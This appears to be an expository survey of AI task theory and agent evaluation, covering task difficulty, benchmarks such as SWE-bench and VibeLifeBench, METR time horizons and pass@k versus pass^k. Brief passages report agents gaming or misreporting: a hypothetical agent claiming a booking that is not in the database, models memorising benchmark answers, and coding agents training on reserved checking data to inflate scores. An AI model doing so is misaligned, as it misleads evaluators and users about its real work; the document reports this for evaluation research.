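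In his asynchronous stochastic tasks, the agent and the environment share a clock, and either can send something at any time. The agent can also sleep until a set time, using no computation while it sleeps. He compares a program that checks for a signal a million times a second with one that sleeps for a tenth of a second between checks. The sleeping program notices the signal 0.05 seconds late on average, but it makes 100,000 times fewer checks. The tasks are stochastic because they normally draw each instance at random.

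Animal experiments raise other difficulties. Researchers have tested Talon, a bottlenose dolphin, and Ana, a sea lion, on comparing two quantities, and they rewarded Talon for choosing the smaller one. An animal usually needs training trials to learn what the experimenter wants, and experimenters cannot reset its memory between trials. When they move from training to measuring an ability, they usually stop giving rewards during a trial because their effect is hard to control.

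Hernández-Orallo separates the score from the rewards. In his definition, rewards are optional signals to the agent, and the score is a number between 0 and 1 for the whole trial that may or may not depend on the rewards. In a maze, for example, one agent may walk straight to the exit without any reward on the way, while a slower one collects many rewards and never gets out. An evaluator who added up the rewards could rank the slower agent higher. Universal intelligence uses the total reward as the score, so the same signal has to both guide the agent and determine its score.

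### Comparing dots without counting

Hernández-Orallo calls a policy acceptable for task μ if its expected score R is high enough:

A(μ) = {π : R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε}.

Unlike Abel and colleagues, who started from the acceptable policies, he has the evaluator choose the tolerance ε first.

He illustrates this with a version of Talon's test. The agent sees two panels, each with between 1 and 16 dots on a four-by-four grid, and has to choose the one with fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the panel with fewer dots is sometimes the darker one. A program that recognises and counts the dots can do this perfectly. He also tried an agent that doesn't count the dots. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of those points fall on a dot.

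| Points per panel | Expected score | At a threshold of 0.8 | At a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8675 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 50 | 0.8495 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 10 | 0.746 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 1 | 0.575 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

Many studies treat 80% correct as success, which corresponds to ε = 0.2. By that standard, the agent passes with 50 or 100 points, though it has no concept of number. That is good enough if the experimenter only wants the right panel chosen four times out of five, but concluding that a sea lion can count requires a threshold higher than any judgement of darkness can reach. However many points the agent samples, it will go wrong when a few large dots cover more of the panel than many small ones.

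### How hard is a task?

The threshold also affects how hard the task is. At 0.5, an agent can simply choose the left panel every time. At 0.8, a sampler with 50 points is enough, and at 1 the agent has to count or do something equally reliable. Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the least that any acceptable policy requires:

difficulty(μ) = the smallest value of L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) for any π in A(μ).

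L is the length of the policy's program in bits, and S is the expected number of computing steps it takes per trial. The formula comes from imagining someone who looks for a policy by trying every program, shortest first. They have to try about 2^L programs to reach one of length L, and run each for up to about S steps. The total work is 2^L · S steps, whose base-2 logarithm is L + log₂ S.

One more bit of program therefore adds as much to the value as doubling the running time. A 20-bit policy that takes 1,000 steps has a value of about 30.0, and a 25-bit policy that takes 10 steps has a value of 28.3. If these were the only acceptable policies, the difficulty would be 28.3.

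A fuller version adds the cost of checking. Because a single trial is weak evidence, the searcher has to repeat trials, especially when the score is close to the threshold. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials needed for 95% confidence as

n ≥ 1.96² · σ² / (expected score − threshold)²,

where σ² is the variance of the score from trial to trial. At a threshold of 0.8, this gives 97 trials for the dot agent with 100 points and 201 for the one with 50.

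Difficulty in this sense belongs to a task, and an instance can be hard only relative to a larger task, such as division in general. Most people would find 1252 ÷ 626 harder than 6 ÷ 3, but if either division were the whole task, printing a stored answer would be enough, as it was for finding a factor of 12.

To measure an instance's difficulty, Hernández-Orallo sets a range of thresholds for acceptable performance on the whole task, from lenient to strict, and finds the policy that meets each one with the fewest resources. The instance's difficulty is the resources needed by the least demanding of these policies that solves it. For example, suppose the task is to continue a series of letters. A program that handles only a few regular patterns solves some instances, including *aaaaaaa*, so that series is easy. The series *aacaeag* requires a more capable program. Instances unlike the rest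 are rated hard, because a policy for the whole task needs extra resources to solve them.

The definition gives an odd result in the dot task. If "always choose left" is the simplest policy at a lenient threshold, every instance with fewer dots on the left counts as trivially easy, even 15 dots against 16. Hernández-Orallo doesn't present any of his formulas for instance difficulty as final. His difficulty values also depend on the reference machine, since L is the length of a program on that machine. The simplest acceptable policy is usually very hard to find, too. Nobody knows the shortest program that books flights acceptably, which is one reason evaluators of language-model agents often use the time a person needs instead.

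Evaluators can use the definition to relate tasks to each other even without exact values. Suppose a test draws each trial at random from one of two tasks, and the evaluator tolerates no errors. If the mixture is no harder than the first task alone, the best policy for the first task also solves the second, and Hernández-Orallo says that the first task covers the second. For example, adding whole numbers covers adding zero to a whole number.

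### What an aircraft engineer has

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) compares AI with aeronautics. If an airline needs an aircraft to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours, engineers can turn this task into preliminary design requirements, then simulate the aircraft with different wind speeds, air pressures and runway lengths. They know how wind speed affects an aircraft, so they can interpret how its behaviour changes when the wind does. Thórisson and colleagues argue that AI researchers have no comparable theory that relates board games to answering questions.

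They sketch what such a theory might look like for physical tasks. A world consists of five things:

- variables, which represent everything that can change;
- dynamics, the rules that turn each state into the next;
- an initial state;
- the values that each variable can take;
- any relations between variables that always hold.

An environment is the part of the world that matters for a particular task or agent. It includes the agent's body, with sensors as variables the agent can read and actuators as variables it can set, but not the agent's "mind". A problem specifies states to reach and states to avoid, and it becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. How the agent learns of the assignment is part of the task, so a robot that receives a written goal has a different task from one that gets only occasional rewards.

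In their example, an agent has to drive a 2-kilogram vehicle 8 metres over a frictionless surface with 10 joules of fuel and a maximum power of 10 joules per second. The table gives their figures for full power and low constant power, along with figures for a short burst, calculated from the same physics.

| Way of driving | Time | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| Full power until the fuel runs out, then coasting | 2.86 seconds | 10 joules |
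| Full power for 0.265 seconds, then coasting | 5.0 seconds | 2.65 joules |
| Constant power of 0.15 joules per second | 9.87 seconds | 1.48 joules |

Without limits on time and fuel, all three count as complete successes. If the vehicle must arrive within six seconds with fuel left, only the short burst succeeds. Thórisson and colleagues want time and energy to be part of every task, because leaving them out assumes an infinite supply.

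*Universal Intelligence*, by contrast, argues that mentioning resources in a definition of intelligence is superfluous or wrong. Legg and Hutter write that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. I think these positions are compatible, because Legg and Hutter are defining a property of a system, while Thórisson and colleagues are describing a piece of work. If a parcel must arrive by Friday, that deadline is part of the task however we define intelligence.

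They list six things that a task theory should make possible:

1. comparing tasks, whether or not they are similar;
2. describing tasks at more abstract or more concrete levels;
3. estimating the time, energy, cost of errors and other resources that a task requires;
4. characterising a task's complexity by quantities such as how much the agent can observe and how late feedback arrives;
5. breaking tasks down into subtasks;
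6. constructing new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

With such a theory, evaluators could compare two systems that had never taken the same test, because they would know how the tests were related. Thórisson and colleagues see no prospect of one standard test for all AI systems, because it would have to suit every system and distinguish between any two of them, and developers would soon build systems that specialize in it.

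One proposed measure of a task's difficulty is the share of all possible action sequences that solve it, which is the chance that an agent acting at random succeeds. For subtasks in series the chances multiply, so two steps with chances of 1/10 and 1/20 have a combined chance of 1/200. But this measure ignores patterns. An agent pressing 0 and 1 at random is just as unlikely to type a thousand 1s as a particular irregular string of the same length. By Hernández-Orallo's measure, the thousand 1s are far easier because a very short program can produce them.

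Some of the tools existed in outline before the 2016 paper. In 2015, Thórisson and colleagues proposed a small language for describing tasks. In their example, an agent moves across a grid towards a goal and gets a reward of 10 at the goal and −1 at every step before that. An evaluator can change a line or two to delay what the agent sees, hide the goal at every other step or make the goal move. If the score then falls, the evaluator knows which change was responsible. But they warned that a small change in the code can have a large effect on the task, and that nobody had yet identified the characteristics that define tasks at a high level.

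According to the 2016 paper, no task theory existed, and someone would have to build one piece by piece. Later work has supplied some possible pieces, including the definitions by Mayer and colleagues and by Wang, and the Harbor catalogue of benchmarks. These help a developer describe a task or choose a test, but the developer can't use them to predict a score on one test from a score on another, the way an engineer can estimate the effect of a stronger headwind.

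### Measuring tasks or abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does particular tasks, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures properties that help it do well across a range of tasks. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car.

It makes sense to test a system with one job on that job. Performance is relatively easy to define, and it doesn't matter whether the system works as a person would. Hernández-Orallo considers this the right approach in fields such as engineering and medicine. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, add the conditions that evaluators know or can control how the task varies and that the system has little need to adapt. A hotel chain that wants an agent only for its own booking site can test it on a representative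 set of bookings.

This approach works less well for an assistant whose users will invent tasks its developers never considered. A high score on many known tasks may come from what Hernández-Orallo calls a "big switch", a system that recognises each task and hands it to a separate program. He remarks that it was really Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. Much of the skill in such a system comes from its designers, who won't be there when a user brings a new task.

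Bieger and colleagues point out that knowing a system's abilities would also help developers see what to improve, users judge which tasks to give it, and adversaries find its weak points. They want evaluators to measure learning as well, for example by recording how performance on a task rises with training time and how much the system's earlier knowledge helps. A test at a single moment can't distinguish a system that learned a task in an hour from one that needed a year.

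But nobody can observe an ability directly, so psychologists infer it from test scores. This works fairly well for people because their performance on different mental tasks is correlated. *Universal Intelligence* warns that the inference can fail for machines. A computer could contain separate programs for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. An evaluator who gives a human test to a machine therefore needs new evidence that it measures the same ability.

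One way to get such evidence is to check whether the measured ability predicts results on new tasks. Hernández-Orallo proposes plotting the share of tasks a system does acceptably at each level of difficulty. If the share is near 100% up to a difficulty of 20 and near zero above 30, an evaluator can predict success on a new task of difficulty 15 and failure on one of difficulty 40. When difficulty is measured only by the length of the shortest acceptable policy, an agent must fail any task whose difficulty exceeds the length of the agent's own program. If it succeeded, its program would be an acceptable policy shorter than the shortest one.

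A single difficulty scale will predict a system's results badly if tasks are hard for different reasons. A system may be good at long calculations and poor at finding its way through a town, and two tasks of difficulty 25 could each require a different one of these skills. To predict the system's results, an evaluator would need to know how much of each ability a task requires and how much of each the system has.

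## What counts as a task in evaluations of language-model agents?

For several years, researchers tested the range of a language model's abilities with a long exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MMLU is a fixed-question test, which means the model gets a set input and answers once, and nothing changes in response. The model doesn't have to write an answer. The evaluator gives it a question with four options, usually after five worked examples, and counts whichever letter the model rates most probable as the next piece of text, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer.

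Random guessing on the multiple-choice test would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3, then among the strongest models, scored 43.9%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would average about 90%. They used multiple choice because there was no standard way to score free text, but the format may not show whether a model can apply what it has learned. GPT-3 could complete the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

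By June 2026, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, had described MMLU as increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between them.

### From a description to a program

Programming tests show the change in small steps. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model reads a short description and writes a function to match. One description asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from 0. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the function should return 5 + 7 = 12.

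The model's output is a program that must map each list to its one correct sum. Infinitely many programs do this, so in classical terms HumanEval poses search problems. Evaluators had often scored such programs by how closely their text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did, so they ran each program on tests instead, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Their new model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong, and when *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests, almost all scores fell.

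Running unknown programs is risky, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated computer where faulty programs could do no harm. The evaluation now had an environment, but only the grader used it. The model had finished before anything ran, so it could not see an error message and try again. Chen and colleagues noted that programmers normally work by trying things and fixing them. To imitate this, they had the model write up to 100 programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed.

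### Repairing a repository

Professional programmers rarely write a program from scratch. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a test based on real repairs to 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original repair changed 33 lines.

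The system receives the issue and the code, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. It passes if the tests that failed before the patch now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. The system does not receive these tests.

The task as stated is an input-output task, and the first evaluations treated it that way. No model could read a whole project at once, so a search program picked the files that best matched the words of the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In almost half the cases, a selection of about 27,000 tokens (pieces of words) included none of the files that needed changing. Larger selections included more of the right files, but Claude 2 did worse with them, apparently because it had trouble picking out the relevant code.

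*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same issues but let them work interactively. The model could search the project, open a file and read up to 100 lines at a time, replace lines, and run programs. After each action it saw the result, including a warning if an edit had broken the syntax. When it finished, its changes to the project's files became its patch.

| Model | Patch in one go | Working interactively |
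|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

The issues and tests had not changed. Part of the gain came from letting the model edit files directly instead of writing a patch by hand. In the one-pass version, only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches were well formed enough to apply to the code. Another part came from the design of the agent harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its actions.

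Claude 3 Opus also scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo in one pass but lower in the interactive setting, so an evaluator choosing a model to repair software would have chosen differently depending on which scores they had. SWE-bench can correctly be described as a mapping from an issue and a project to a set of acceptable patches, but a score on it means little without knowing whether the system could explore the project and try out changes.

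Scores rose quickly after that. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that engineers had checked, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best result of 80.9%. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it because some of the tests rejected correct repairs and models had learned some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of one problem, reproduced details of both the issue and the original repair word for word. Models can still use memorized answers when a test lets them interact with an environment. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* omits SWE-bench and reports results on newer coding tests, including 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2.

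### From grids to games

The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, departed further from earlier tasks by requiring the solver to infer the mapping from examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner with every cell correct, so each puzzle is still a strict input-output task.

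In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI grid puzzles within the contest's cost limit. A harder series, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The agent sees a grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions. It has to learn by playing what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how far it gets and on how many actions it takes compared with people.

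Thórisson and colleagues argued that how an agent learns its goal is part of the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear case because its games come without written rules. An agent has to plan and also choose actions for what they will reveal, and careless exploration uses extra moves. If the rules were written down, the same games would mostly test planning. In a grid puzzle, the solver is given the examples at the start, so it never has to decide which one to look at next.

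### Anthropic's vocabulary

Once a test can take hundreds of steps, evaluators need terms for its parts. This section and later ones use the terms defined in the guide that Anthropic published in January 2026.

| Term | Meaning | For a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One test, with defined inputs and criteria for success | A request for a particular flight, and the rule for passing |
| Trial | One attempt at the task | One run, from the first page to the agent's last message |
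| Grader | The logic that scores some aspect of the attempt | A program that looks for the reservation |
| Transcript | The complete record of the trial | Every page, click and message |
| Outcome | The final state of the environment | A reservation in the database, or none |

The last two rows can conflict, as when an agent reports a booking that isn't in the database. A grader that read only the final message would pass that agent. This conflict can't arise in MMLU, because the model's answer is the only thing to grade.

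The outcome isn't always enough either. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent handles a refund request. Some checks concern the outcome, such as whether the customer's ticket is marked as resolved. Others concern the transcript, which must show that the agent verified the customer's identity and finished within ten turns. An agent that skipped the identity check could leave the same refund in the database as one that made it.

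"Task" here means a single case, which the earlier sections called an instance. Jimenez and colleagues call each of the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench a "task instance", while Hendrycks and colleagues call each of their 57 subjects a task, with at least 100 questions per subject. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the word even more broadly in its evaluation software, Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Tasks*, part of the Inspect documentation, a task consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, so all of SWE-bench could be one task. The solver is the method for getting answers out of the model, such as a loop that lets it use tools. Each task therefore comes with a default solver, which users can replace without changing the rest. Two evaluations that report results on "100 tasks" may differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on what "task" means in each.

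### A task as a world with a clock

Two benchmarks from 2026 define their tasks formally. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests personal assistants on jobs that last for weeks, such as planning a family trip or following a dispute with a landlord. It defines a task as

τ = (W₀, E, K, P, R).

One of its tasks is a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents, and the parts can be explained with it.

- W₀ is the initial state of the world, meaning the data in each simulated service at the start, such as flights, hotels and the user's email.
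- E is the timeline of events, such as messages from the user, reports about visa rules and delays to flights.
- K is the set of services the agent may use, out of 22.
- P is the persona and workspace, which includes the user's preferences and circumstances and what the agent may do without asking.
- R is the set of checks that determine the score, each with a weight.

Some requirements appear in the background material but not in the request. The mother's passport expires too soon for entry to Japan, and the father's insulin has to travel in the cabin with a doctor's letter. A fraudulent email asking for a visa fee also arrives.

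The world changes in steps. If Wⱼ is its state after event j, then

Wⱼ = apply(Wⱼ₋₁, eⱼ, aⱼ),

where eⱼ is the event and aⱼ is whatever the agent does in response. Most events give the agent a turn, but about a fifth are silent changes, for which aⱼ is empty. Suppose a silent change delays the flight home on day 17, and on day 18 the user asks for a restaurant. An agent that simply recommends one has answered the request correctly and still doesn't know about the delay. It will find out only if it looks up the booking again without being asked. This is a partially observable task, like the road with the flooded ford, except that here the agent can go and look whenever it has a turn.

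The score is the total weight of the checks the agent passes, as a percentage of the weight of all the checks. Suppose a task had three checks: staying within the budget (weight 5), adjusting the plan to the delay (weight 3) and recording the hotel in the calendar (weight 2). An agent that did everything except stay within the budget would score 50. Real tasks have a median of 58 checks. Some checks cover several stages, such as whether total spending ever exceeded the budget, so they evaluate the whole course of events, as Russell and Norvig's performance measure does.

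In *VibeLifeBench*, the best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.5% of the weighted checks over three trials of each task. This doesn't mean that it completed a third of the tasks. It passed 52.0% of the stage-by-stage checks in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last third. All seven models got worse over the timeline, though scores had almost no correlation with how many days a task covered. *VibeLifeBench* attributes the difficulty mainly to keeping up earlier commitments rather than to the length of the task.

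### A task as a contract

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, wanted to compare models across many existing tests. They adapted 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks so that every model could attempt them with the same software, and defined each task by six parts:

τ = (p, W₀, T, C, G, t_max).

Here p is the written instruction, W₀ the initial workspace (the files the agent starts with), T the set of available tools and t_max the time limit. G is the scorer, which may be a program, a language model or a combination. C is the "artifact contract", which lists the files the agent has to leave behind, each with a test φ that returns 1 if the file's contents are valid and 0 if they aren't.

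The agent satisfies the contract if

Sat = (file 1 exists) · φ₁ · (file 2 exists) · φ₂ · …

comes to 1, where "exists" also counts as 1 or 0. If a booking agent had to save an itinerary and a table of costs, one missing file would make the whole product 0, however good the other was. The scorer then judges how well the agent did the work. Even a one-step question takes this form, because the agent has to save its answer in the right place. A fixed question is thus a special case of the definition, in which the workspace and the tools hardly matter.

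Comparing the two definitions part by part shows where they differ.

| | *VibeLifeBench* | *OmniStepBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Persona, workspace and messages along the timeline | p |
| Starting state | W₀ | W₀ |
| Means of acting | K | T |
| Changes from outside | E | No separate part |
| Standard of success | R | C and G |
| Limit | The end of the timeline | t_max |

Both definitions keep much of the input-output form. Someone writes an instruction and a rule for judging the result before any agent starts. The rule maps what the agent leaves behind to a score, which for many checks is only pass or fail. There is no longer a list of correct actions. Neither definition includes a probability distribution over instances, as Hernández-Orallo's does. Each describes a single case, and the benchmark averages over its cases. Neither includes a discount factor either. If speed matters,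 the designer sets a time limit or a check with a deadline.

Results within OmniStepBench depend heavily on the kind of task. On tasks with images and other non-text input, GPT-5.5 scored 90.0 on those that needed only one step and 42.4 on those that needed several steps and tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.0 and 67.6 on the same two groups of tasks. As with the two models on SWE-bench, the model that was better at single answers was worse at extended work, although the one-step and multi-step groups also contain different problems.

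### How long would it take a person?

A score of 32.5 on one of these benchmarks isn't comparable to 67.6 on the other, because the weight of a check about insulin and the validity of a file have no common unit. One way to put different tasks on a common scale is to compare how long each would take a skilled person, which is much easier to find out than the length of Hernández-Orallo's shortest acceptable program.

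METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced a measure of this kind in March 2025. It timed people with relevant skills on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a few seconds to many hours. It then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is exactly 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length changes the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

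Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The curve gives these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. With a steeper curve (β = 2) and the same 50% horizon, it would reach 80% on tasks of up to 37 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how much work an employer could safely give them.

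METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2025, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The interval is wide because the collection contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail. An evaluator needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and long tasks are expensive to create and time.

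A five-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, and the model itself may finish in ten minutes. A model with that horizon won't necessarily complete half of the five-hour assignments in a given job, because the test tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much office work has neither. METR found lower success rates on messier tasks.

The human times are also open to dispute. METR found that contractors who were new to a software project took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve its issues as the people who maintained it. If an issue takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor three hours, whether it counts as a short or long task depends on who is timed. The contractor's time is arguably the fairer comparison for a model that has never seen the project, but a company that already employs the maintainer will care about the maintainer's 20 minutes.

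Like any single scale of difficulty, time also groups together tasks that are hard for different reasons, such as heavy reading and repetition. The fitted curve averages over the collection's mix of tasks, so I would trust it more for comparing models on similar software work than for predicting whether a model can run a three-week renovation.

### Work that somebody paid for

The Remote Labor Index compares finished work instead of measuring time. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard, so a building plan and an animated advertisement count equally.

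The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reports a score of 41.3%, which would be 99 projects.

| System | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

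The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by a single project, which is no basis for preferring either model. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is far too large to explain by a difference of one project.

From the outside, the index's tasks look much like input-output tasks. The agent receives a brief and some files and returns a finished product, and it can't ask the client what they meant. It has to interact with software to do the work, but the index leaves out the client's side of the job, such as changing their mind or asking for another version. To include a client who sees a draft halfway through, an evaluation would need something closer to the timeline in *VibeLifeBench*.

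Whether a model succeeds at a task also depends on the standard of comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, not even the model that had matched or beaten a paid freelancer on two in five projects.

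## How is performance measured when every attempt can differ?

A language model can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, with the same instructions and software. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials in which a model had to add a small feature to Django, a Python project. The model wrote the same 93 tokens both times, then continued with "Let me search" in the first trial and "Let me check" in the second. In the first, it went straight to a single file and put its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

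The model was running at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most probable next token and so never vary. In practice, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token ranks as most probable, and one different token can change everything that follows.

### Variation within a task and between tasks

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes randomness in the agent's actions from differences between the problems it faces. Problems can differ in the data on the page, the page's design or the screen where the agent starts. Repeating one problem shows how reliably the agent solves it, but not how well the agent handles others.

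Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put both kinds of variation into one formula. If an evaluator runs N tasks R times each,

variance of the average score = (σ² + w/R) / N,

where σ² is the variance of the success rate from task to task, and w is the average of p(1 − p), with p the success rate on each task. More trials per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

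Suppose two agents each score 50% on 100 tasks. One always passes the same half and fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of passing each task. The table shows the standard error when each score is used to estimate performance on new tasks of the same kind.

| Agent | 1 trial per task | 5 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tasks | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50% chance on every task | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |

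For someone who cares only about these 100 tasks, the first agent's score is exact after one trial each.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems, so most models were closer to the first agent. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. The questions were fixed, each trial produced one answer, and the temperature was fairly low, so the figures may not apply to agents.

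Small changes to the starting state can affect an agent's performance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all three trials on 61.2% of tasks when the starting state was identical, and on 55.7% when two of the three had cosmetic changes. Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect, and some of the apparent randomness came from the agent choosing between reasonable readings of the request. Rewriting the instructions to state the criteria for success raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5 passed all three trials from 45.4% to 57.6%.

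### At least once, or every time

When Chen and colleagues counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of up to 100 programs passed, they were using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the opposite measure, pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. If an agent has success rate p on a task and the trials are independent,

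pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 75% success rate has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3, or 1 − 0.25³) and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3, or 0.75³). Pass^3 is therefore the chance that three customers with the same request will all get the right result. Yao and colleagues wanted this kind of measure because their test simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single trials in the shop, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

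An evaluator can estimate either measure from recorded trials by counting groups of trials. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Of the 120 possible groups of three trials, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, which is too high on average because it can count the same success more than once.

The evaluator has to calculate both measures for each task and then average them, because a benchmark's average success rate doesn't determine either one. An agent that always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 75% on both pass@3 and pass^3. Bjarnason and colleagues' results for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, fall between the extremes. Its average success rate in one agent harness was 34.4%.

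| | Measured | If every task had a 34.4% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five trials succeeds | 52.9% | 88% |
| All five trials succeed | 15.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be wide even for a strong agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results were mixed on roughly 42%. A single trial would have shown each of those mixed tasks as either a pass or a fail.

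### Attempts that leave something behind

A developer who asks for three programs can test them all, keep one that works and delete the others. The failed programs use a little computing time but have no other effect. Pass@k was designed for this situation, although it assumes that the developer has tests for choosing a program. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts on 77.5% of the HumanEval problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, the chosen program passed on 44.5% of the problems.

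D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is a misuse for agents that operate software, because an attempt changes the state of the application. Suppose a booking agent has a 75% success rate, every failure buys a wrong, non-refundable ticket, and the agent tries again until it succeeds or has made three attempts. The traveller gets the right ticket 98% of the time, as pass@3 predicts. But 25% of the time the traveller has also paid for at least one wrong one. (On a test that always starts from the same state and responds identically, pass@k is also the expected score of a script that blindly replays a recorded success.)

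The objection doesn't apply when an agent works on a copy of some files, because the user can throw the copy away. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. One attempt by an agent gave a median of 0.7412, and keeping the best of three gave 0.7493.

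Attempts that broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for checking, first had to be rejected. Only 10 of the 312 attempts broke the rules, but they included the seven with the highest scores. A user who kept the highest-scoring attempt would have been especially likely to pick one of them.

### Three successes in three trials

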